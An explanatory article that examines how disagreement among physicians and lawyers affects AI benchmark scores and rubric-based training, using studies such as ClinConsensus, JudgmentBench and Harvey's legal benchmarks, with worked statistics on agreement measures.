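The largest comparison here comes from *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a medical test for AI models from the technology company Alibaba. Two groups of Chinese physicians graded answers from 11 AI models, marking each of 30 criteria per answer as met or not met. The paper compared 82,500 of these decisions from each group. The first group had 90 physicians, 80 of them residents (doctors still in specialist training). The second had 45 physicians, who were more senior.

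Zheng and colleagues measured agreement with macro-F1. This statistic gives equal weight to agreement on "met" and agreement on "not met", however common each verdict is. If a is the number of criteria that both groups mark as met, b the number that both mark as not met, and d the number on which they split, then:

F1 for "met" = 2a / (2a + d)

F1 for "not met" = 2b / (2b + d)

Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. In the 400 HealthBench-style cases above, these would be 526 / 616 = 0.85 for "met" and 94 / 184 = 0.51 for "not met", giving a macro-F1 of 0.68. Two graders who gave verdicts at random, with the same share favourable, would score about 0.50, so a macro-F1 of 0.70 is much closer to guessing than "70%" sounds. Ismail and colleagues warn against comparing macro-F1 directly with percentage agreement for this reason.

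The two Chinese groups had an average macro-F1 of 0.772. Because both marked slightly more than half of the criteria as met, this corresponds to raw agreement of about 77% and a kappa of about 0.54. They agreed about as often as the HealthBench physicians did, but their kappa is higher because their verdicts were more evenly split between met and not met, which made chance agreement less likely.

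Agreement varied with the model that wrote the answers, from 0.706 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2. In one case, about a patient with diabetes, chest tightness and blood pressure of 160/98, the groups' macro-F1 was 0.921 for Grok 4.1 Fast's answer but 0.253 for Claude Opus 4.6's. Claude's answer was clinically plausible, but it often gave general advice where the criteria asked for specifics, such as when to seek emergency care. The physicians disagreed about whether general advice was enough. A vendor could reduce this kind of disagreement by training its system to spell out every point, though patients might not find the longer answers more useful.

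The differences between models may also come from the graders, because different doctors graded different models. The four models with the highest agreement each had more than 20 graders from the senior group, while the other seven had 12 or fewer.

### Disagreement in ordinary medicine

Doctors also disagree about patients' diagnoses. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) asked 115 US pathologists to diagnose breast biopsies, using one slide per biopsy. The pathologists matched the diagnosis of a three-member expert panel 75.3% of the time. They matched it 96% of the time for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia, abnormal cells that are not cancer but increase the risk of it. The panel members, working independently, had been unanimous on only 75% of the slides.

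The researchers deliberately included many difficult slides, which may have exaggerated the error rate, according to *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet. Some of the mismatches also may not be errors. Elmore and colleagues point out that there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predicted patients' outcomes better than the other pathologists' diagnoses did.

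Individual doctors are not always consistent either. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same atypia slide twice repeated their own diagnosis 53% of the time. Similar inconsistency may explain some of the HealthBench splits.

Psychiatric diagnosis is a closer comparison for kappa. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports how often two clinicians who interviewed the same patient on separate occasions reached the same diagnosis. Kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder but only 0.28 for major depression, where it ranged from 0.13 to 0.42 across four hospitals and clinics. The researchers called values from 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable", a range that includes the HealthBench estimate of 0.36.

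The clinicians in those trials had a harder task in one respect, because a patient may describe their symptoms differently on different days, whereas the HealthBench physicians read the same text. An editorial, *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, adds that the clinicians had to reach a diagnosis from a single interview with little other information.

Vendors can fairly cite these studies in their defence, because a panel that disagrees about a fifth of its verdicts may be no more careless than other doctors. But doctors have ways of handling disagreement about a patient. Elmore and colleagues, for example, suggest that patients with atypia and their doctors consider a formal second opinion before starting more intensive monitoring or preventive drugs. Someone using a health chatbot, however, can't tell from its overall score which answers would have divided the panel.

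### "As well as doctors agree with each other"

HealthBench uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to grade most answers. It reports that the model agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, with both rates ranging from 55% to 75%. Findings like this suggest only that, on average, grading with the model introduces about as much disagreement as adding another doctor would. That is useful to a company with thousands of answers to grade, but matching another doctor is a modest standard when doctors often disagree.

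Agreeing with doctors as often as they agree with each other is a modest standard, as the 400 cases above show. The two doctors agree on 310 of them, so a model has to agree with each doctor in 310 cases on average to match that rate. In the 90 split cases it will always agree with one of the two, which gives it an average of 45 agreements per doctor whatever it decides. It therefore needs only 265 more from the 310 cases on which the doctors agree, and could contradict both of them in the other 45, about one in seven. The comparison is fair, because a third doctor with the same agreement rate would contradict them just as often, but meeting the standard would not reassure a patient if those 45 cases included dangerous advice.

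A model grader also differs from a third doctor because it can make the same mistake in every case it grades. In Zheng and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1 agreed with the two groups of physicians almost as well as they agreed with each other, with an average macro-F1 of 0.759 compared with 0.772. But it was much stricter than either group, marking only 36.9% of criteria as met, while the physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%.

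A model that grades answers can even agree with doctors more than doctors agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues trained a smaller model on physicians' verdicts, and it averaged 0.826. They tested it on answers from AI models that it hadn't seen in training, but it may have learned the physicians' habits if the same physicians supplied the verdicts for both training and testing. Ismail and colleagues cite a similar result from MedHELM, another medical test, in which a jury of language models had an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians, against 0.43 between clinicians. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that the models were probably more self-consistent than the clinicians, not better judges.

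The choice of comparison also affects how a model ranks against physicians. The best model grader in the German study, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority verdict. Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, which gave a kappa of 0.709, slightly above the model's. Using the kappa of 0.612 between two individual physicians instead would have made the model look better than a doctor, because a majority verdict is steadier than one person's.

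Their comparison left out answers that a grader declined to judge. On the hardest questions, the typical physician declined to judge about 14% of the answers for lack of expertise, while Gemini 3 Flash gave a verdict on all 19,000 answers in the study. Four of the five models that graded their own answers also rated them 8 to 16 percentage points higher than models from other families did. Philipp and colleagues state that their results do not establish clinical safety.

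Some studies report that AI graders agree closely with doctors without reporting how often doctors agree with each other. Ismail and colleagues found that three AI graders matched clinicians' verdicts on 92.8% to 94.6% of 552 judgments. Only one clinician gave a verdict on each judgment, and when at least two of the models disagreed with it, the researchers asked the clinician to reconsider. They present the models as a check on expert graders, not as a replacement for them.

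The less doctors agree with each other, the easier it is to justify a claim that a model matches their level of agreement. On the measure Jafari and colleagues used, a model could match the psychiatrists' agreement with a score below 0.3. The score needed would be lowest for responses about suicide and self-harm.

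## How often do lawyers disagree about the same AI work?

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026), practising lawyers choosing the better of two AI-written documents disagreed with the majority of their colleagues about one time in three. Some of that disagreement arises because legal work often has no single right answer, even when the facts are complete.

In *There is no free benchmark*, Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that the correct answer to a question about eviction can differ between counties and changes when legislatures or courts change the law. They contrast this with a chest X-ray, which shows the same signs of pneumonia wherever the patient lives. Medicine is less settled than this contrast suggests, since pathologists often disagree about the same slide, but they don't need to know which county a slide came from to interpret it.

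Lawyers also work for one side. A clause that lets a supplier choose the court for any dispute is good drafting for the supplier but bad for its customer. Two customers might also want different things. The project page for LegalBench V2, a legal benchmark in development, gives the example of a clause that is technically correct but doesn't suit the client's tolerance for risk. Guha and colleagues add that lawyers have no universally accepted measure of a good contract, and that a brief's persuasiveness may depend on the judge and the opponent.

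Court results do not reliably show which brief is better, because the facts or the law can decide a case however well the briefs are written. Yang and colleagues therefore argue against testing graders by asking them which of two briefs won, since a grader who did well might only be good at recognising strong cases.

### From 60% to 90% on BigLaw Bench

Harvey's BigLaw Bench nevertheless gives each piece of legal work a single score. Harvey reports that general-purpose models' scores rose from 60% in the generation of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 to 90% in the generation of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. It calls the criteria "objective" and says that experts agreed on a correct view even in some tasks that seemed subjective, but it does not say how many experts agreed. One such task was to predict whether certain actions would trigger a most-favoured-nation clause, which entitles an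 investor to terms that a fund offers to others.

Outsiders have doubted that the scoring is so objective. Ranjan and Ma (2024), in *Motivations for Reframing Large Language Model Benchmarking for Legal Applications*, complained that the points looked arbitrary, with style and structure counting for much less than individual facts. They also cited earlier research showing that even senior attorneys rarely reached the same conclusions.

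Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics directly, using 30 of BigLaw Bench's 100 tasks, including one on a most-favoured-nation clause. They recruited 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large US firms, and the other 40 came through Snorkel AI, a company that supplies expert-labelled data.

The researchers needed a measure of quality that did not depend on the methods they were comparing, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write each answer at one of three quality levels. They instructed the model to make the answer excellent, good or intermediate in analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions for each task and level, so two lawyers working on the same task usually read different documents.

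For each task, a lawyer read three answers, one from each level. The lawyer either scored them against Harvey's rubric or chose the better answer in each pair, but never both. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices. They typically spent 4.7 minutes on a rubric score and 1.9 minutes on a choice.

The researchers then pooled the results for each task and compared the resulting order with the intended one. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which for three levels without ties is:

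ρ = 1 − (d₁² + d₂² + d₃²) / 4

Each d is the difference between a level's intended position and its actual position. The intended order scores 1, the reverse order scores −1, and an order with two neighbours swapped scores 0.5. Random orders average 0. Across the 30 tasks, the average was 0.150 for rubric scores and 0.908 for pairwise choices.

The same contrast appears in the share of tasks on which the pooled results put the higher level first:

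| Comparison | Rubric scores | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Good above intermediate | 60.0% | 93.3% |
| Excellent above good | 53.3% | 83.3% |
| Excellent above intermediate | 56.7% | 96.7% |

With only 30 tasks, none of the rubric figures differs reliably from the 50% expected by chance. The rubrics did worst on transactional work, such as contracts and share offerings, where the average correlation was −0.094, compared with 0.429 in litigation.

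The individual criteria help explain this. Two answers from different levels earned identical points on a single criterion about three-quarters of the time. In a sample of 84 criteria, 80% corresponded to one of the six qualities, usually completeness. Under a checklist like that, a memo can earn points for mentioning a deadline but none for good advice on how to meet it.

The lawyers agreed moderately well on the rubric scores. In the 206 cases where more than one lawyer scored the same answer, their reliability was 0.442, where 1 is perfect. So a vendor could truthfully report fair agreement among its graders on a rubric that barely separates better work from worse.

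### A clear majority of divided lawyers

The correlation of 0.908 makes the lawyers look more united than they were. Individually, they preferred the higher-level answer in only 66.9% of comparisons. Each comparison on each task received an average of 17 choices. If 17 lawyers choose independently, and each has a 66.9% chance of preferring the higher level, a majority will prefer it about 93% of the time. Pooling the choices therefore turns a modest shared tendency into a nearly perfect ranking and hides the third of choices that went the other way.

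On average, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers' choices in 66.2% of cases. Two lawyers picked at random agreed in only 55.3% of cases, compared with 50% if they had tossed coins. They would agree about as often if each chose independently and preferred the higher level about two-thirds of the time (0.669² + 0.331² = 0.557).

If chance agreement is 50%, the lawyers' 55.3% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.11, compared with roughly 0.36 for the HealthBench physicians. This doesn't prove that lawyers are more divided than doctors, because the physicians read the same answer while the lawyers usually read different versions. Some of the lawyers' disagreement may therefore reflect differences between the documents.

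The researchers also made the choices difficult on purpose. With some of their other methods of varying quality, an AI judge could tell the answers apart up to 90% of the time. They chose a method under which GPT-5.4 preferred the higher of two neighbouring quality levels only 67% to 69% of the time. Lawyers would presumably agree more often if one memo were sound and the other very poor.

Length is a bigger problem for the pairwise results. The excellent answers were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones, and always choosing the longer document would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time. To test the effect, 12 of the lawyers repeated 300 comparisons they had already made, with the same excellent answer but a longer alternative. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the original alternative 700, the new alternative had about 1,300. The lawyers' preference for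 the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

Yang and colleagues separate the effect of length, L, from everything else, Q, by assuming that the replacement reversed only the effect of length:

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L

0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

This gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so length accounts for about two-thirds of the original preference. If the answers had been equally long, the excellent ones would have won about 57% of the time. The researchers caution that the lawyers may not have been biased, because a longer analysis can cover more exceptions, and that the new answers may have differed in more than length. Still, a company that replaced its rubric with lawyers' preferences could reward longer memos.

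The most experienced lawyers were the least likely to follow the researchers' intended ranking. Those with at least 20 years' experience chose the higher level 55.7% of the time, against 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior group had only seven lawyers, and they may have read less carefully. They may also have preferred the shorter memos that the researchers had labelled intermediate, in which case they disagreed with the researchers about what makes a memo excellent.

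The researchers acknowledge other limits. Their prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real memo might be thorough but unclear. The prompts may also have left stylistic clues that lawyers could notice without engaging with the substance. Other rubrics might have done better, and the results may not apply in other countries or in fields such as family and criminal law. Harvey supplied the tasks, Snorkel AI supported the project, and each company has an employee among the authors. Harvey presumably wanted its own rubrics to do better, so its involvement is unlikely to explain their poor results.

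### What a score of 90% supports

A model that scores 90% on BigLaw Bench has earned most of the points that Harvey's lawyers thought worth listing. The rise from 60% is real progress, partly on questions with agreed answers. According to Harvey, many early models confused statements that are not hearsay under US evidence law with statements that are hearsay but still admissible. Most models now distinguish them correctly.

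*JudgmentBench* compared answers that one model wrote under different instructions. A rubric that misses the differences between those answers could still detect the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5, so the paper doesn't cast doubt on that progress. It does suggest that a law firm should not give much weight to a difference of two or three points between current products.

The 90% is a share of points, so it also doesn't mean that nine in ten lawyers would accept the work. It doesn't mean that lawyers would prefer a 90% memo to an 85% one either.

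The score can also depend on who applies the rubric. GPT-5.4 gave the excellent answers more points than the intermediate ones, 10.3 against 9.4 on average. But it also deducted more from them for faults, 3.0 against 1.9, so their net score was slightly lower, 7.3 against 7.5. The lawyers' rubric scores changed little when the researchers removed the penalties.

Yang and colleagues do not conclude that vendors should abandon rubrics. A rubric can show that a memo left out a filing deadline, while a pairwise choice records only which memo a lawyer preferred.

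### Law professors agreed more often

Lawyers can agree more than this when they read the same answers. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 US contract-law professors wrote short answers to questions that students might ask. The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons, mostly between a colleague's answer and an AI model's. They preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time.

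When at least two professors judged the same pair of answers, they agreed in about 65% of cases for hypothetical problems and 77% for policy questions. Salinas and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared professional standard, but the general preference for AI answers would produce some of this agreement. On hypothetical problems, the professors chose Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer 74% of the time. Judges who chose independently at that rate would agree in about 62% of cases, so the observed 65% is little evidence of a shared standard beyond that preference.

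The 77% for policy questions is much better evidence, and surprising, because these questions ask for an argument rather than a known answer. The professors may agree on what makes an argument good even when they would argue for different policies. They also all taught from the same casebook, and only 16 of the 60 invited professors took part, so the whole profession may not share their standard.

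### When attorneys prefer the AI to the reference answer

How to interpret CoCounsel's result on CoCounsel Bench, Thomson Reuters' own test, also depends on how far lawyers share a standard. Attorneys preferred the AI's work to the reference answer on nearly 40% of 50 tasks. They considered correctness, completeness, readability and whether the work as a whole was fit for professional use. According to Alexander, the average task would take a lawyer an estimated six hours, and CoCounsel finished each one in under eight minutes.

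The result may mean that the AI is excellent. More than 100 legal experts contributed to the company's test, and attorneys both drafted and reviewed the reference answers. It would be impressive if CoCounsel improved on such answers in minutes by finding a defence that the attorney who drafted them had missed.

It may also mean that the reference answers were contestable, and a reviewing attorney might have written something different. Whether an AI beats an expert also depends on which expert wrote the answer. In the professors' study, the two AI models won 97% of comparisons against the lowest-ranked professor and 49% against the highest-ranked. The professors wrote quick answers without research, so the gap might be narrower for work that colleagues had reviewed.

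Inconsistent reviewing could produce a similar figure. Suppose the reference answer was better on all 50 tasks and one attorney reviewed each task. If these attorneys were as consistent as the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, they would still prefer the AI's answer on about 17 tasks (50 × 0.331), not far below the 19 or 20 implied by "nearly 40%". The real reviewers may have been more reliable, particularly if the two answers were further apart in quality, but Alexander gives no agreement rate that would show whether they were.

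Thomson Reuters could test which explanation is right by asking a second lawyer to answer each task independently. If reviewers preferred the second lawyer's answer to the first's on 40% of tasks, CoCounsel would have done about as well as another lawyer. If they preferred it on only 10%, CoCounsel's answers would have been preferred four times as often as another lawyer's. The reviewers' reasons would also help. They might prefer the AI's answer because the first lawyer missed a binding precedent, which is an error, or because the AI advised more caution, which may only reflect the reviewer's own caution.

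Either explanation is a problem for the reference answers, which Alexander describes as the "gold-standard" Thomson Reuters measures its system against. If attorneys prefer something else on nearly two tasks in five, a grader that rewards closeness to the reference could lower CoCounsel's score for differences the attorneys liked.

### A leaderboard for each lawyer

Guha, in *LegalBench2* (2026), proposes keeping lawyers' disagreements instead of settling them. The original LegalBench (2023) scores models on whether they give the expected answers to 162 tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the top score in October 2026, at 88.56%, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench* page. Guha argues that much legal work does not suit this kind of scoring, because answers are better or worse rather than right or wrong, and experts can reasonably disagree about which is better. He counts Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark,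 which uses all-or-nothing scoring, among the tests that treat quality as objective.

Several attorneys compare pairs of responses for each LegalBench2 task, so researchers can build a separate leaderboard for each attorney. The tasks come from areas including business transactions, litigation, arbitration and civil legal aid, so the test covers more than the large-firm work in BigLaw Bench.

In an invented example, two lawyers each compare ten memos from model X with ten from model Y. The first likes short, firm advice and chooses X eight times. The second wants every exception covered and chooses Y eight times. A combined leaderboard shows the models tied at ten wins each, although neither lawyer considers them equal. If each lawyer had a separate leaderboard, a firm could use the one from the lawyer whose practice and tastes are closest to its own.

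This is a change from *There is no free benchmark*, which Guha also co-wrote. That paper recommends using more graders to average over individual preferences. Averaging is a sensible way to estimate what lawyers in general like, but it discards information that a client with an unusual appetite for risk would want.

The project also aims to test AI graders that predict which of two responses an attorney would prefer. In the worked example on the LegalBench V2 page, one summary of a court ruling puts the outcome first and explains its limits, while the other buries the outcome in procedural history and omits the limits. Most litigators would probably choose the first, so the example tests basic competence more than contested judgment. Where attorneys do disagree, a grader can't predict what "an experienced litigator" would prefer without information about that particular litigator.

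Guha's abstract describes the benchmark but gives no results. The law faculty of the National University of Singapore lists the paper for a conference on 10 and 11 December 2026.

A separate leaderboard for each attorney would be reliable only after that attorney had made many comparisons. Vendors could also advertise only the leaderboards they top, and with 20 attorneys on the panel, several vendors might truthfully claim that their product is a lawyer's first choice.

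## What happens to disagreement on the way from the expert panel to the published score?

The rule a vendor uses to resolve disagreements among its experts can change a system's score by 40 points, even if the system and the experts' opinions stay the same.

Suppose five doctors judge 100 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a patient with a certain rash should see a doctor the same day. They all agree on 60 and split three to two on the other 40. System A always gives the majority's answer. System B gives the shared answer on the 60 but the minority's answer on the 40.

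| Scoring rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| The majority's answer counts as correct | 100% | 60% |
| Average agreement with a single doctor | 84% | 76% |
| The vendor drops the 40 split criteria | 100% | 100% |

On a split criterion, System A agrees with three of the five doctors, so its average agreement is 60 + 40 × 3/5 = 84%. System B agrees with two of the five, so its average is 60 + 40 × 2/5 = 76%. No system could average more than 84%, because it can agree with at most three of the five doctors on a split criterion.

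System B agrees with the doctors exactly as often as they agree with one another, yet it scores 60% under majority vote. Five doctors form ten pairs, and in a three-to-two split only four of those pairs agree. Two doctors picked at random therefore agree, on average, on 60 + 40 × 4/10 = 76 criteria.

None of these scores shows who dissented. If the same two doctors dissent every time, the panel probably has two schools of opinion, and System B gives exactly the advice those two would give. If the dissenters keep changing, the 40 splits may come from close cases or lapses of attention.

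### How developers settle split verdicts

The simplest rule for settling disagreement is a majority vote. In *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project led by the Chinese technology company Ant Group, three physicians chose the better of two AI answers to each of 7,034 health questions. They were unanimous on 55.2% of the questions and split two to one on the rest, about 3,150 questions. The researchers took the majority's choice as the "clinician consensus preference" and from then on gave a two-to-one vote the same weight as a unanimous one.

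Two physicians usually graded each case in HealthBench, so a majority vote can't settle most of the disagreements.

Developers also use votes to decide which criteria to keep. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), a test of medical consultations, three experts vote on each criterion, and keeping it takes two of the three votes. If four in ten qualified doctors would delete a criterion, a panel of three picked at random would keep it about 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). The final rubric would not distinguish it from a criterion that everyone supports.

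*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, argues that majority voting silences minority perspectives by treating disagreement as noise. It describes the problem as worst in subjective tasks, such as deciding whether a comment is toxic. The argument probably applies to the tone of a reply about self-harm, but less to whether an answer gives the right dose.

Another approach is to send difficult cases to a senior expert. *ReportLogic* (2026), which tests the logic of AI-written research reports, gave an expert the cases where three graders had no majority or where their disagreement suggested real ambiguity. The expert reread the reports, the rubric and the graders' reasons. This is better than counting votes because the expert considers why the graders disagreed and can catch obvious mistakes. But the result is still one person's opinion, and a reader who sees only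 the final labels can't tell it from a unanimous verdict. In the example of the five doctors, a senior doctor who sided with the minority on half of the splits would give both systems 80%.

Experts can also revise a text until they agree on it. After the vote, Lyu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 which answer the majority preferred and had it draft a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question. They did not ask the model to represent the dissenter's reasons. One physician then suggested changes and another audited them, and this was repeated until both accepted the rubric. They accepted 75.3% of the rubrics in the first round, and no rubric took more than three rounds.

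The apparently strong consensus may partly reflect limited time. The physicians spent a combined 632 hours on the work, or about five and a half minutes per rubric, and some may have accepted a criterion they disliked because it wasn't worth another round. We can't tell from the number of rounds who gave way or on which criteria.

Experts can also discuss their disagreements before anyone writes a rubric. For *LexRubric* (2026), a legal test with 12,337 criteria, experts first agreed on standards for eight kinds of situation, including how to respond under uncertainty. Any disagreement they settled then would not appear in a later measure of how consistently graders applied the rubrics.

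Dropping contested items raises agreement more directly. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test from Vals AI, includes only questions whose answers are objective enough for attorneys to agree on. Drozdov and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes strategy, client counselling, negotiation and drafting choices with no single correct answer. The exclusion is reasonable for a test of legal research, but a high score would not support a vendor's claim that its system gives good strategic advice. Even after this screening, pairs of attorneys agreed on only 83.4% of 341 rubric items. Three attorneys graded each item, so this implies a two-to-one split on about a quarter of them.

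In the same benchmark, one practising attorney writes the question, the answer and the criteria, which become official after at least one other attorney reviews them. As with Thomson Reuters' reference answers, a reviewer's approval doesn't show that the reviewer would have written the same thing.

A model grader then applies the official view to thousands of answers. Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 partly because it agreed with the majority of the three attorneys on 87.4% of items. This check is sensible, but it counts the grader as wrong whenever it agrees with a dissenting attorney, however good that attorney's reasons were.

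In Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute*, the developers checked the grader against verdicts from two larger models, not from lawyers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on more than 95% of criteria, and the developers used those shared verdicts as the standard. GPT-5 Mini matched them more than 97% of the time, so it became the grader. The comparison left out the criteria on which the two larger models disagreed, which are probably among the hardest to judge. If both models misread a criterion in the same way, GPT-5 Mini would score higher by repeating the mistake.

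### When one criterion decides the whole task

Disagreement matters more under the all-pass scoring of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, because one unmet criterion fails the whole task. In *Parthenon Law*, Geng and Liu (2026) ran AI agents on all 1,251 public tasks, which average about 60 criteria each and range from 23 to 194.

*The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) quotes one of these criteria, which requires a document's executive summary to include the total contract value of $43.2 million. Anyone can check the figure, but a competent lawyer could put it in the body and keep the summary for the risks.

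Suppose a competent lawyer would reject 1% of the criteria, and that each rejection is independent of the others. The chance that a task with 60 criteria contains at least one the lawyer rejects is:

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.45

Even with 99% agreement with the rubrics, about 45% of tasks of average length have at least one disputed criterion. The share is 21% for tasks with 23 criteria and 86% for tasks with 194.

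A lawyer who made no mistakes but rejected 1% of the criteria on their own judgment would complete only 55% of average-length tasks. At 2%, they would complete about 30%. But rejections may well cluster, because Harvey writes four to nine criteria for each legal issue in its example task. If the lawyer rejected criteria in blocks of five, they would still complete about 89% of tasks at a 1% rejection rate.

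According to Geng and Liu, these figures are hypothetical because nobody has published a controlled run of human lawyers on the benchmark. They list human accuracy as 100% in every practice area, meaning that a lawyer's work is acceptable only when everything in it survives review. Because the 100% is a definition of acceptable work rather than a measurement, a reader who compares it with the AI's 90.2% would overestimate how well one lawyer would do against another's rubric.

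AI systems have improved quickly on the benchmark. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports that the best model completed 7.1% of tasks in May. By November, the best score was 27.1%, which Vals AI reported for Gemini 4 Argon, and Muse Ember and Muse Spark Open each scored 25.0%. The testing software and graders changed in between, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

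Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses the same benchmark but gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, an error that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 leads that ranking with 20.8% of tasks. Three models show how much the choice of test matters:

| Model | Tasks completed, Vals AI | Tasks completed, Artificial Analysis | Criteria met, Vals AI | Criteria met, Artificial Analysis | Material hallucinations per task, Artificial Analysis |
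|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 96.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 95.7% | 91.2% | 0.36 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 94.6% | 93.8% | 0.06 |

GPT-6.2 Astra comes last of the three in one ranking and first in the other. The two companies also use different software and graders, so the hallucination rule may not explain the whole reversal. But Artificial Analysis added the rule because Harvey found in its studies that hallucinations strongly affected which work lawyers preferred, an effect the original rubrics evidently didn't capture.

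Vals AI and Artificial Analysis handle disagreement between AI graders better than most vendors handle disagreement between experts. Vals AI averages the pass rates from two graders. Artificial Analysis uses three and gives a task a third of a point if only one of them passes it. The company also reports how often a system misses no more than one or two criteria, so buyers can see how many failures were narrow. Neither method measures whether lawyers would have accepted the criteria.

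There is still a good case for all-pass scoring. Most of the failures Geng and Liu analysed were not matters of taste. About two thirds were missing facts, wrong numbers or dates, misused legal rules, incomplete coverage, or the wrong form of document, and only the last of these seems likely to include many differences in style. An error that makes a client miss a deadline does harm even if the work meets the other 59 criteria.

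Disagreement about a single criterion doesn't always change the result. In the test by Drozdov and colleagues, attorneys agreed on 87.9% of all-pass verdicts, slightly more than on individual criteria. Two attorneys can fail the same answer for different reasons and still count as agreeing. This happens less often as systems improve. When an AI misses only one or two criteria per task, a single disputed criterion is much more likely to decide the verdict.

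### How the majority's view gets into the product

Because developers also train systems on rubric scores, a rule that settles a disagreement in the test can settle it in the product too. In the method Lyu and colleagues used, the model writes eight answers to each question, and training favours or discourages each one according to its advantage:

A = (R − μ) / σ

R is the answer's reward, μ is the average reward of the eight answers, and σ is the standard deviation of those rewards, which measures how much they vary.

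Suppose a rubric has ten equal criteria, one of which the panel adopted by three votes to two. Four answers meet all ten criteria, and the other four miss only the contested one. The rewards are 1.0 and 0.9, with an average of 0.95 and a standard deviation of about 0.053, so the advantages are about +0.94 and −0.94. The advantages would be the same if the second group had met no criteria, because the formula divides by the standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the gap in rewards. When answers are otherwise equally good, the contested criterion alone determines what the model learns from that question.

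Training would still favour the majority if the doctors' votes were used as partial credit, because an answer that followed the majority would earn 0.6 on that criterion and one that followed the minority would earn 0.4. Any reward based on average agreement has the same effect, since System A's 84% beats System B's 76%. To keep the minority's view, a developer would have to reward answers that mention it, or let users choose which approach the system follows.

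The effect can spread well beyond the questions the experts saw. Lyu and colleagues grouped their physician-approved rubrics and, with physicians' help, condensed them into 119 general principles. GPT-5.1 then used the principles to write rubrics for another 16,872 questions. Under one principle, the model being trained should avoid definitive diagnoses or doses on serious topics when the case needs an examination or test. Many doctors would approve, but a doctor who thinks a likely diagnosis is more useful to a worried patient would find that training had discouraged the model from giving one.

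Training with the physician-revised rubrics raised a small model's score on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health questions, from 5.2 to 22.9, and adding the additional questions raised it to 27.2. The unrevised rubrics raised it to 21.2, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the revisions, although GPT-5.1 had drafted those rubrics from physicians' choices. HealthBench also uses physician-written rubrics, so the scores don't measure what the outvoted physicians would think of the new answers, which the researchers could find out by asking them.

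*Health-SCORE* (2026) describes a similar method that turns recurring qualities of good answers into reusable rubrics. Developers can use these rubrics to train a model or put them in its instructions. Models trained on them did about as well as models trained on rubrics that people had written for each question.

In law, Harvey trained an experimental model called Tenet on about 1,750 tasks with expert rubrics. Training nearly doubled the number of Legal Agent Benchmark tasks the model completed. The reward increases with the share of criteria met and the number of legal issues solved, with a bonus for meeting every criterion. A memo that meets 49 of 50 criteria but departs from the rubric on one contested point loses the bonus. A lawyer who prefers that memo's approach to the contested point could still ask for it, but would have to know it existed.

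Some developers remove disputed material before it can affect training. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses "consensus" to mean agreement among three language models. Each model proposes 20 to 30 criteria for a medical question, and a fourth keeps only those that all three support, up to ten per question. Two medical experts later rated the resulting rubrics as more clinically relevant than criteria from a single model. However, a rubric would omit a rare but dangerous drug interaction if only one of the three models proposed it.

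*Judging the Judges* (2026) examines answers left out of training because AI graders disagreed about them. One rubric required the answer to state that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. An AI concluded that overriding the refusal could be justified to save the child's mother, and graders gave its answer very different marks, which the paper attributes to how strictly each grader applied the rubric. Dropping the answer removes that inconsistency, but whoever wrote the criterion had already decided which side of the disagreement about the child's refusal would count as correct.

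### Ways to keep the disagreement

The most direct alternative is to publish the votes. A vendor could report that both systems in the first example matched the doctors on all 60 unanimous criteria, and that on the other 40 System A sided with three doctors and System B with two. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend separating contested cases from agreed ones in this way, because it would help distinguish a capable system from one that happens to share one group's opinions. One of the measures they use for each case is the share of expert pairs who disagree:

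D = 2ab / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of experts, a is the number who marked the criterion as met, and b is the number who did not. A three-to-two split gives D = 0.6 and a four-to-one split gives 0.4. With two experts, D can only be 0 or 1, so a vendor would need larger panels to tell a lone objection from an even split. Because larger panels cost more, a vendor could use them for only a random sample of cases.

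Borgohain and Mariathas also cite a calculation that shows why a score should be reported with an agreement rate. If experts reproduce the official answers only 70% of the time, an AI's measured agreement with those answers could be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

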